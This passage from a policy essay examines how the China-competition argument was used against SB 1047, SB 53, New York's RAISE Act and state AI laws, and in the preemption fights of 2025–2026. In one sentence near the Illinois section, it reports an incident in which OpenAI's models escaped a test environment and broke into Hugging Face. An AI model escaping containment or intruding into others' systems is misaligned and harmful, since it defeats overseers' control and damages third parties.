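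The defence of open models is hard to reconcile with wanting to stay ahead of China. Once an American company publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers can download and improve the model as easily as American start-ups can. Opponents of the bill could reply that openness helps American research more than Chinese research. Lofgren implied this when she credited open science with most of the discoveries behind modern AI, but none of these letters compared the benefits to the two countries.

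### Wiener's replies

Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument". According to Fortune, he said the bill would apply to any business that offered services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. He added that people had made similar predictions about California's data-privacy law, and that the state had remained the centre of the industry.

This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would send jobs to Texas, but a weaker one to the China argument. The bill would have covered a Chinese developer that trained a large enough model and sold access to it in California, but it could not have slowed a company that trained models in Beijing for Chinese customers. American developers could not have avoided the duties by moving, so any delay the bill caused would have affected every leading one that wanted Californian customers.

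Wiener's other replies addressed the size of that delay. He said SB 1047 only required the largest laboratories to carry out safety evaluations they had already publicly promised. If they were keeping those promises, most of the testing would have happened anyway and the bill would have added little delay, though the audits, records and exposure to lawsuits were new burdens. He also told Lofgren that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The final text supports him, because it covers only models the developer controls. Entrepreneurs who ran their own copy of an open model could therefore have kept using it during a shutdown, but those who used a model through its developer's servers could not.

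Wiener said OpenAI's letter didn't criticise a single provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. His office's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), cited support from Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Weber welcomed the bill's security measures because adversaries might steal a powerful AI system, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*.

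Weber's point makes competition with China a possible reason to support the bill, since a rule that delayed American developers by a month but stopped a rival from stealing their best model could have lengthened the American lead. Whether SB 1047 would have done so depended on how well developers already guarded their models, and on whether its requirement of "reasonable" protection would have stopped a determined foreign government. Support from two former officials shows that people concerned with national security disagreed about the bill, but it doesn't settle either question.

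### Newsom's veto

Newsom's (2024) veto message never mentions China or any other foreign competitor. He objected chiefly to the bill's thresholds. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even for basic tasks, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

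Newsom began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation that served the public good. These concerns would apply equally if China had no AI industry. His complaint that the bill left out small models even conflicts with the China argument, because covering them would have burdened more American developers.

Newsom also rejected part of OpenAI's case, disagreeing with people who said that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren welcomed the veto but repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (*Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

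Some supporters of SB 1047 doubted the reasons Newsom gave in his veto message. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his newsletter thezvi that nobody could believe Newsom would have signed a broader version, and pointed out that the governor had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" a few weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thought Newsom feared for the industry, had given in to lobbying or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

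If Mowshowitz was right about the lobbying, the China argument might have influenced Newsom without appearing in his veto message. Khosla and Kelly published their op-eds when only the governor's decision remained, and the subheading of Kelly's warned of handing China an advantage. But many of the groups that asked for a veto had not used the argument, so lobbying could have succeeded without it. Kohler also gives it little attention in his overview, written while Newsom was deciding. The main disputes he lists are whether catastrophic risks were real, whether Washington would act in time and whether it would be better to regulate misuse. Opponents raised American competitiveness often enough for Kohler to report it, but the evidence that the China argument decided the veto is weak.

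The competitiveness argument did not persuade the legislature either. Both houses passed the bill by large margins after OpenAI, Lofgren and several trade groups had objected. The opponents did change the bill, since the August concessions removed the features that made liability hardest to predict. The concession on lawsuits before harm followed a proposal from Anthropic, which had objected to complex legal obligations. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and their recommendations led to SB 53, the 2025 disclosure law.

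### The Durbin–Hawley liability bill

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal on AI liability. In September of that year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal liability bill whose full title includes the word "Leadership". The bill would have treated AI systems as products and allowed injured people, as well as state and federal attorneys general, to sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. Hawley had suggested a similar remedy at the Senate hearing in May 2023.

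Unlike SB 1047, the bill covered ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, and it applied to developers regardless of how much computing power they used. But it set no duties before training, so it could have slowed a frontier developer only by making the company more cautious about what it released.

The federal bill would have required foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. A Chinese company with American customers would have faced the same claims as an American one, though a claimant might have struggled to collect money from a company with no American assets. As with SB 1047, a developer that sold only in China would have faced no such claims. Opponents of the federal bill could therefore also make the objection that SIIA and CTA made in California, that uncertain liability would take away American companies' competitive advantage. It is unclear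 how far they did so, or whether they mentioned China.

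## Transparency and incident reporting: SB 53, the RAISE Act and later state laws

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's next bill on frontier models, SB 53. Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The two bills had the same author, went to the same governor and affected largely the same companies, so they are the closest thing to a controlled test of whether opponents' use of the China argument depended on the kind of rule. If it did, they should have used it less against SB 53.

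### What SB 53 requires

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the contents of the law's safety frameworks and reports. In its framework, a developer must explain which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but they must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who work on these risks when they report them.

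Little in SB 53 could delay a release, because a developer can include the required report on a new model in the system card, a technical document that the leading companies already issued. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. The law also lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

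The duty to comply with the published framework is the only provision that could cause significant delay. A company that promised two months of testing and released a model after one would break the law. But the company chooses what to promise, and can change the promise if it publishes its reasons.

Under SB 53 as enacted, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 a step forward but thought its penalties were weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

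SB 53 was stricter before its last round of amendments. Legislators removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers, and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

They also narrowed the definition of an incident. A developer must now report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If Chinese hackers copied the best American model and used it for their own research, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. Anyone who wanted to protect the American lead had a reason to keep that duty, since a stolen model could save a rival far more time than the developer would spend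 writing a short report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill required the largest AI companies to publish protocols against serious misuse of their models, such as the creation of biological weapons, and to disclose serious incidents. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it.

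The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June was tougher than SB 53 in two respects, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty for breaking the transparency rules could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. However, it did not require a separate report on each released model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Negotiations with Hochul lowered both maximum penalties.

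### The same organisations a year later

The table below follows six of the organisations that took a public position on SB 1047. They include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

| Organisation | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and named China once | Asked for other ways to comply with state rules and named China at more length |
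| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it and said Chinese companies were catching up | Criticised it and spoke of winning "the AI race" |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed it without naming China | Opposed it and warned of work moving "abroad" |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it "a positive step" |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed it on other grounds | Was not among the listed opponents |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave measured support | Supported it |

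OpenAI did the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, making more of competition with China when the bill was lighter. Its 2024 letter against SB 1047, a much heavier bill than SB 53, mentioned China in only half a sentence. On 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom about state AI rules in general. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had slowed California's aerospace industry.

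Lehane's complaint, however, was about inconsistency between rules. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He said the EU code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code. If OpenAI could accept those requirements in the EU without losing to China, similar requirements in California would not by themselves make it lose. That left the burden of meeting similar requirements twice in different forms, which Lehane did not estimate. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) repeated the point about China and cited 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures, but did not say how many of them would have affected frontier models.

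Newsom gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. The enacted law lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, but it does not extend this to the EU code. OpenAI then said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Neither OpenAI nor Meta had openly championed the bill.

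Andreessen Horowitz became less explicit about China. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in an August letter that foreign and especially Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, which made this "the worst time" to add burdens. That is an argument for premise 3, because a small lead is easier to lose. The firm also warned that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China, because SB 1047 regulated the making of a model even if it was never sold. It gave weaker evidence for this than for its claim that foreign companies were catching up. It cited technology companies that had moved to Texas, but such moves cost California jobs without reducing the American lead. It also cited Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the EU.

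A year later the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said that SB 53 still regulated how companies develop AI, which risked squeezing out start-ups, slowing innovation and entrenching the biggest companies. He said smart regulation could "help us win the AI race", but Washington had to lead. He told Reuters, in a remark that Industry Insider — California repeated, that the law's "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for state regulation, because start-ups could not cope with 50 sets of rules. The word "race" still alludes to the rivalry with China, but McCune used it to ask for a federal law. His objection on behalf of start-ups makes more sense as a fear of what other states might do next than as a criticism of SB 53 itself, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. McCune acknowledged that the law took account of start-ups' needs.

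Chamber of Progress did not mention China in either case. In its letter on SB 53, which the Senate's floor analysis reprints, the association responded to an earlier draft and criticized a cost threshold that the final bill didn't contain. It wrote that vague definitions of risk could push AI development "out of state or abroad". It also argued that detailed reports would erode a developer's competitive edge and reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers. A disclosure law could more plausibly help a foreign rival in this way than by causing delay. The law partly addresses this concern by allowing redactions, although companies must describe what they removed and why.

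Another letter on SB 53 cited China for the opposite purpose, as a reason to extend the rule to more companies, including American ones. It came from the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, which had asked for a veto of SB 1047 and warned that other countries might come to dominate AI. They opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, but welcomed the changes already made. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could build a powerful and potentially risky model, and complained that the $500 million threshold would leave such developers out. The example came from the expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. They also warned that foreign adversaries might steal the confidential risk summaries from the state. After the bill passed, CCIA joined Chamber of Progress in asking Newsom for a veto.

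Anthropic had objected to SB 1047 as too rigid. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "mixed feelings" because precise tests would quickly go out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. When it endorsed SB 53, the company still preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them (Anthropic, 2025). It told legislators that without the bill, developers might cut back their safety work to compete. Competition is usually cited as a reason against binding rules, but here it is a reason for them. The argument applies only among companies that the law binds, which leaves out a developer that trains and sells its models in China.

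The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is not on the list of SB 53's opponents, but this is weak evidence that it had no objection, since OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz are also not on it and both complained in public.

Newsom did not mention China in his signing message or in his earlier veto message. He wrote that the expert report had given California a way to balance innovation with public safety, and he asked the legislature to align the law with any federal standard at least as protective.

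### What else changed between the two bills

SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047, but competition with China remained part of the industry's main argument against regulation, according to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*. The weaker opposition is consistent with companies objecting less to disclosure than to liability, though several other changes by September 2025 could each explain part of the difference.

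Newsom had commissioned the expert report on which Wiener based the new bill, so a veto would have meant rejecting his own advisers. Before the signing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* expected SB 53 to fare better than the earlier bill for that reason and because it only required transparency. Companies had also had another year to make safety frameworks routine. A California State Senate press release described the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, and companies lose little when a law requires what they already do.

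Federal politics had also changed. President Trump had replaced President Biden, and in the summer of 2025 Congress came close to barring states from enforcing AI laws. A company that hoped for federal preemption had less need to defeat each state bill, and more reason to talk about the number of bills than the contents of any one. McCune expressed that hope when he called his recent conversations in Congress about a federal standard encouraging.

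Finally, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with the American frontier, which made the China argument more persuasive against any rule, light or heavy. This could explain OpenAI's sharper language in 2025. It could also hide an effect of the type of rule, because companies might have cited China even more against a second liability bill. The comparison suggests only that opposition to California's rules fell as the rules became lighter, while use of the China argument did not, and that companies that still used it directed it mainly at state regulation in general.

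### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future made the plainest use of the China argument against a disclosure law. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates. Leading the Future started in the summer of 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir.

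In November 2025 the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, called the RAISE Act a clear example of the patchwork of state laws that would "slow American progress and open the door for China", according to a CNBC report carried in Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). They also said such bills would undermine national security. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and had worked at Palantir, replied that people who feared being regulated by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves".

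Moffatt and Vlasto asserted premise 1 and concluded that the race would be lost, without explaining how publishing a protocol or reporting an incident would delay a model. In their defense, the act had a 72-hour deadline and penalties that were then ten times California's, and other states might add more duties. But a $10 million penalty is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and the company can avoid it by filing its reports. The statement shows that opponents did not reserve the argument for rules that could stop or delay a release. Andreessen Horowitz did not mention China in its September comments on SB 53, but by November it was funding a group that accused the sponsor of a similar law of helping China win.

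The group continued to use the argument for one national rulebook. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it would back leaders who would help the country "win the race against China", and accused groups that wanted to "open the door for China" of endangering the economy and children (NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*). When the group endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, Vlasto said its candidates would pass a "strong and smart" national framework that would beat China and protect users (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026)). A rival network, Public First, promised $50 million for candidates from both parties who supported AI regulation.

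Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and who supported a moratorium on building data centres. Voters who believed that the act would help China had no reason to prefer Lasher, so his win was not clearly a victory for the super PAC's message. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* likewise warned against treating the result as a simple success for AI money.

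The group's advertising makes the result even harder to interpret. It attacked Bores partly over the RAISE Act, but by February it had also spent $1 million on an advertisement about his work at Palantir, which one of its own backers had co-founded. A voter who turned against Bores because of that advertisement had not accepted the claim about China, and may not have heard it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC intervened, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was on Bores's side of the dispute, so his explanation calls for some caution, but it fits the group's reaction. Asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the group would go on supporting candidates who wanted a national framework.

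Polling doesn't show whether the argument persuaded anyone in New York either. NOTUS cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, which suggests most people would accept premise 1 and still want the rules. But they might answer differently if the question said that China would take the lead as a result. To measure the argument's effect, a researcher would have needed to ask similar groups of New York voters about the RAISE Act with and without the claim about China.

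### Utah and Illinois

Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, which did not become law. The bill used the same compute threshold as SB 53, so it was aimed at the leading developers. The White House called it "unfixable", which suggests that it objected to the state regulating AI at all and would probably not have accepted a lighter version. Axios places the episode in the administration's wider campaign against state AI laws and does not mention China as a reason. Trump's officials often used the China argument elsewhere and may have had it in mind, but there is no good evidence that they used it on Fiefia. He later won his race for the state Senate while openly criticising AI super PACs, and said he would keep working on the issue.

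In SB 315, Illinois took up audits, which California's legislators had cut from SB 53. Audits go further than disclosure because an outsider checks what the company has written. An annual audit would not delay a release unless the law required the company to wait for the auditor. In August 2025, Leading the Future had named Illinois as one of the four states where it would first build operations, but it is unclear whether the group or anyone else cited competition with China in opposing this bill.

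By then OpenAI no longer objected to audits in California. In August 2026, after security incidents involving its own models, it asked the state for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 9 September it endorsed four bills awaiting Newsom's decision. According to Nair (2026), SB 813 would require independent assessments of AI risk and AB 1405 would set standards for the auditors. Nair connects the change to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thirteen months earlier, Lehane had told Newsom that inconsistent state rules would benefit China. The bills OpenAI now supported would add state duties beyond those in SB 53. Chinese competition had hardly eased, but the visible harm to be weighed against it under premise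 4 had grown.

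## Preemption: the case for overriding state laws

Chris Lehane's complaint to Governor Newsom about inconsistent state standards was part of a larger campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. Opponents of state laws who cite China in favour of preemption need to claim only that the laws together would slow American developers, not that any single bill would. This argument applies as much to a disclosure law in one state as to a liability law in another, because the objection is to states making the rules at all.

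The argument for preemption is also harder to check. Preemption would spare developers the combined delay from state laws, minus any delay from a federal replacement. The combined delay may be much less than the total of each law's delay counted separately, since a company facing three similar reporting laws can write one report that satisfies the strictest. Developers would avoid all of that delay if Congress put nothing in place of the state laws, but they could end up slower than before if it enacted something tougher. In early 2025 most supporters of preemption wanted no binding federal rule in exchange, but by the summer of 2026 some of them were sponsoring one.

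### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The leading developers all wrote about keeping the American lead, but Meyer (2025) reported in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that they did not all want the same things.

OpenAI (2025) made the fullest case for preemption on grounds of competition with China. It wrote on 13 March that DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It also said China had four strategic advantages: the state's ability to marshal money and energy, its infrastructure deals abroad, Chinese developers' freedom to ignore copyright, and "regulatory arbitrage". OpenAI used the last term to mean that Chinese companies gain when American states pass laws that are easier to enforce against American companies.

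OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would share what they knew about risks and receive protection from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. It also wanted relief from the uncertainty caused by state liability regimes. It offered no binding federal duty in return, and conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but did not say how many concerned frontier models or how long any of them would delay a frontier model.

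The argument that state laws are hard to enforce against Chinese developers is partly right. As with SB 1047, a state can regulate the products that a Chinese company sells there but not its research in China, and a model that anyone can download for free is harder to control. But a federal law would reach research in China no better than a state law does, so the difficulty of enforcement counts against every American rule and is no reason to prefer a federal one. The argument supported OpenAI's request only because OpenAI wanted to replace the state laws with a voluntary programme.

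Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It warned that fragmented rules would slow development and said policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition". But it named China only in a passage about patents, where it raised the concern that foreign companies could use wrongly granted American patents to block American AI.

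Google asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. It also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers. Both objections would apply equally to a federal law, so preemption alone would not resolve them. For the most capable models, Google preferred voluntary federal evaluations that other countries would accept in place of their own.

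Anthropic wrote more about China than Google did but did not ask for preemption. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wanted the United States to remain "dominant over China", mainly through tighter export controls (including on the H20, a chip introduced for sale to China) and better security at American laboratories. It pointed out that the theft of one frontier model could badly damage export controls, because the thief would obtain a model trained on chips it was not allowed to buy.

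Anthropic also used a Chinese model, R1, to argue for government testing. In Anthropic's tests, R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to examine such models quickly, whether foreign or American. It thought the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if the evidence showed that such risks existed. After the White House published the plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called export controls and transparency standards crucial next steps for American leadership.

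All three companies accepted that the American lead mattered a great deal, which is a large part of premise 4, but they differed on premise 1. OpenAI and Google expected state laws to slow them down, while Anthropic focused on slowing China and treated disclosure as compatible with staying ahead.

### Cruz's hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held the hearing on competitiveness at which Sam Altman called prior government approval "disastrous". The committee had announced in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that it would examine how removing regulatory barriers could "secure U.S. dominance".

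Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China and could do so by following its own example from the early internet. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), he praised the ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998 and credited it with keeping state laws from breaking up online commerce. He promised a bill that would "prevent needless state overregulation". The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the tax moratorium cost states revenue, whereas blocking their safety laws removes protections that Congress may not have replaced.

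In the speech, he extended the China argument beyond heavy rules such as licensing, and criticised audits, risk assessments and even official guidance on best practice. He said the United States could not allow regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", to choke innovation.

Cruz described SB 1047 as a "California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had been overwhelmingly defeated. Both houses had passed the bill before Newsom vetoed it, and it would not have required approval for a release. Cruz then asked how harmful a "prior approval" process would be. All four witnesses agreed that it would be harmful or cause friction, but the question concerned licensing, which no major state bill proposed. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned against approval requirements "including at state levels". Michael Intrator, who headed the data-centre company CoreWeave, came closest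 to making the case for preemption when he said that a patchwork of rules would make it harder to build.

The Democratic senator Brian Schatz replied that he knew of nobody on the committee in either party who was proposing European-style prior approval. He added that the country needed to know what it was racing for, and that the aim was for American values to prevail.

Altman said the United States was ahead of China by "not a huge amount of time", which supports premise 3, that even a short delay could be damaging. But when Senator Tim Sheehy asked each of the same four witnesses for five words on what the government should do, they named electricians, education, supply chains and the ability to build large projects. Smith thought the race would depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Three of the four said the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology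 should set AI standards, and Intrator expected common standards to speed companies up. Altman thought such standards unnecessary but possibly helpful.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that the Senate was preparing to override all state and local AI laws without trying to replace them, which is an accurate description of the moratorium.

### The moratorium and the vote of 99 to 1

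The budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. According to Abiri, supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the supporters included Microsoft, Meta and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios.

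The clause reached far beyond frontier models. It threatened state laws on children's online safety and on the copying of musicians' voices, which have little to do with how fast a company trains its next model. Even at its strongest, the China argument would have justified overriding only the state laws that could slow frontier developers. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2025) later came closer to this by proposing that Congress override state laws on the design, training and validation of models and leave states their general consumer-protection laws.

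Cruz wanted to put the moratorium in a budget bill, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. He therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants, so that a state that regulated AI would put its grant money at risk. Cruz said this applied to $500 million for AI projects, while opponents warned that it would endanger all $42 billion of a programme to extend broadband internet. The link "backfired", according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Senators from rural states could now oppose the moratorium to protect their states' internet connections, whatever they thought about China.

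State officials from both parties also objected, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican opponents in the Senate valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to the grants. These objections are about losing state authority and do not contradict any of the four premises. But they show that many politicians in the president's own party did not think the race with China outweighed their states' laws.

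Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the resistance in the Senate. She agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' voices, then withdrew from it a day later. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her as saying the moratorium could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not reject preemption in principle, but said Congress should first pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy to replace the state protections the moratorium would remove.

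Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 for an amendment to remove the moratorium. Blackburn had sponsored the amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, called the result a "monumental win for Republican Governors", Sentinel Colorado reported.

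The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for the amendment after his compromise collapsed, and he admitted that many colleagues would have preferred not to vote on the matter. He claimed that President Trump had called the five-year version a terrific agreement and that it would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Nobody can test whether it would have passed, because the Senate never voted on it.

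Cruz also named China among those who had "hated the moratorium", alongside Newsom and a teachers' union leader, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. This reverses the usual China argument by suggesting that the moratorium's opponents were on China's side. It does not address the senators' stated objections about children, artists, state laws and broadband. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether the Senate believed that state AI laws would help China. It does show that this belief, where senators held it, was not enough to pass so broad a ban without accompanying federal rules.

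### The executive order of December 2025

The administration persisted after the vote. In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, though it also said Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*, Cruz later asked Kratsios at a hearing why the administration thought laws such as California's and Colorado's were a threat, and Kratsios called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation". House Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December.

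On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. Arroyo (2025) goes through it section by section in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulated commerce between states. The commerce secretary had to list state laws that burdened innovation and make states with onerous ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. This restored a version of the link between AI laws and broadband money that the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

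The order explicitly targeted disclosure laws, among others. The commerce secretary had to identify state laws that violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to disclose information. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. A law like SB 53, which requires little more than documents, could therefore be challenged on free speech grounds or overridden by a federal standard.

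The order told Trump's advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules but leave alone state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own purchases of AI. These exceptions applied to the proposed law, and the order's sections on lawsuits and grants did not repeat them. Sacks said the administration would target only "the most onerous examples" of state regulation and would not oppose measures to protect children, according to *Why President Trump signed an executive order to block state AI regulations* (Cooper, 2025). The administration could change that policy.

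Trump cited competition with China as a reason for the order. He told reporters that the AI race would have only one winner, and that Chinese companies had a single place to go for government approval. He said American companies could forget about their investments if they needed approval from each of the 50 states.

No American frontier developer needed 50 approvals, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any. Cooper cites a professional association of privacy specialists that counted only four states with laws setting rules for AI across the private sector: Colorado, California, Utah and Texas. Trump may have been using "approvals" loosely to mean compliance with different laws, and more states could have followed those four. But in making his comparison, he also concedes that Chinese developers need official approval, which weakens premise 2. Taken literally, the comparison supports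 having one American regulator with the power to approve models, much like the agency Altman proposed in 2023, but the order created no such regulator.

In the same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. If the administration's main concern was the length of the US lead, it could have protected that lead more directly by refusing the sales. One defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. Even so, it is hard to argue that the lead could survive the export of several hundred thousand advanced chips but not a California reporting duty.

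### The federal bills of 2026

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers of CCIA, a trade group, welcomed the framework for underlining the urgency of American leadership in AI, Broadband Breakfast reported. CCIA also continued to fight individual state bills. In May it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

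Two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then proposed a federal rule with binding duties. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was released on 4 June. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and left laws on the use of AI in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The displaced laws would have included a California law requiring summaries of training data. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that federal law would impose similar duties and state attorneys general could still enforce them.

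The duties closely resembled those of SB 53, including the published safety framework and the $500 million revenue threshold. The penalties were much heavier and could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

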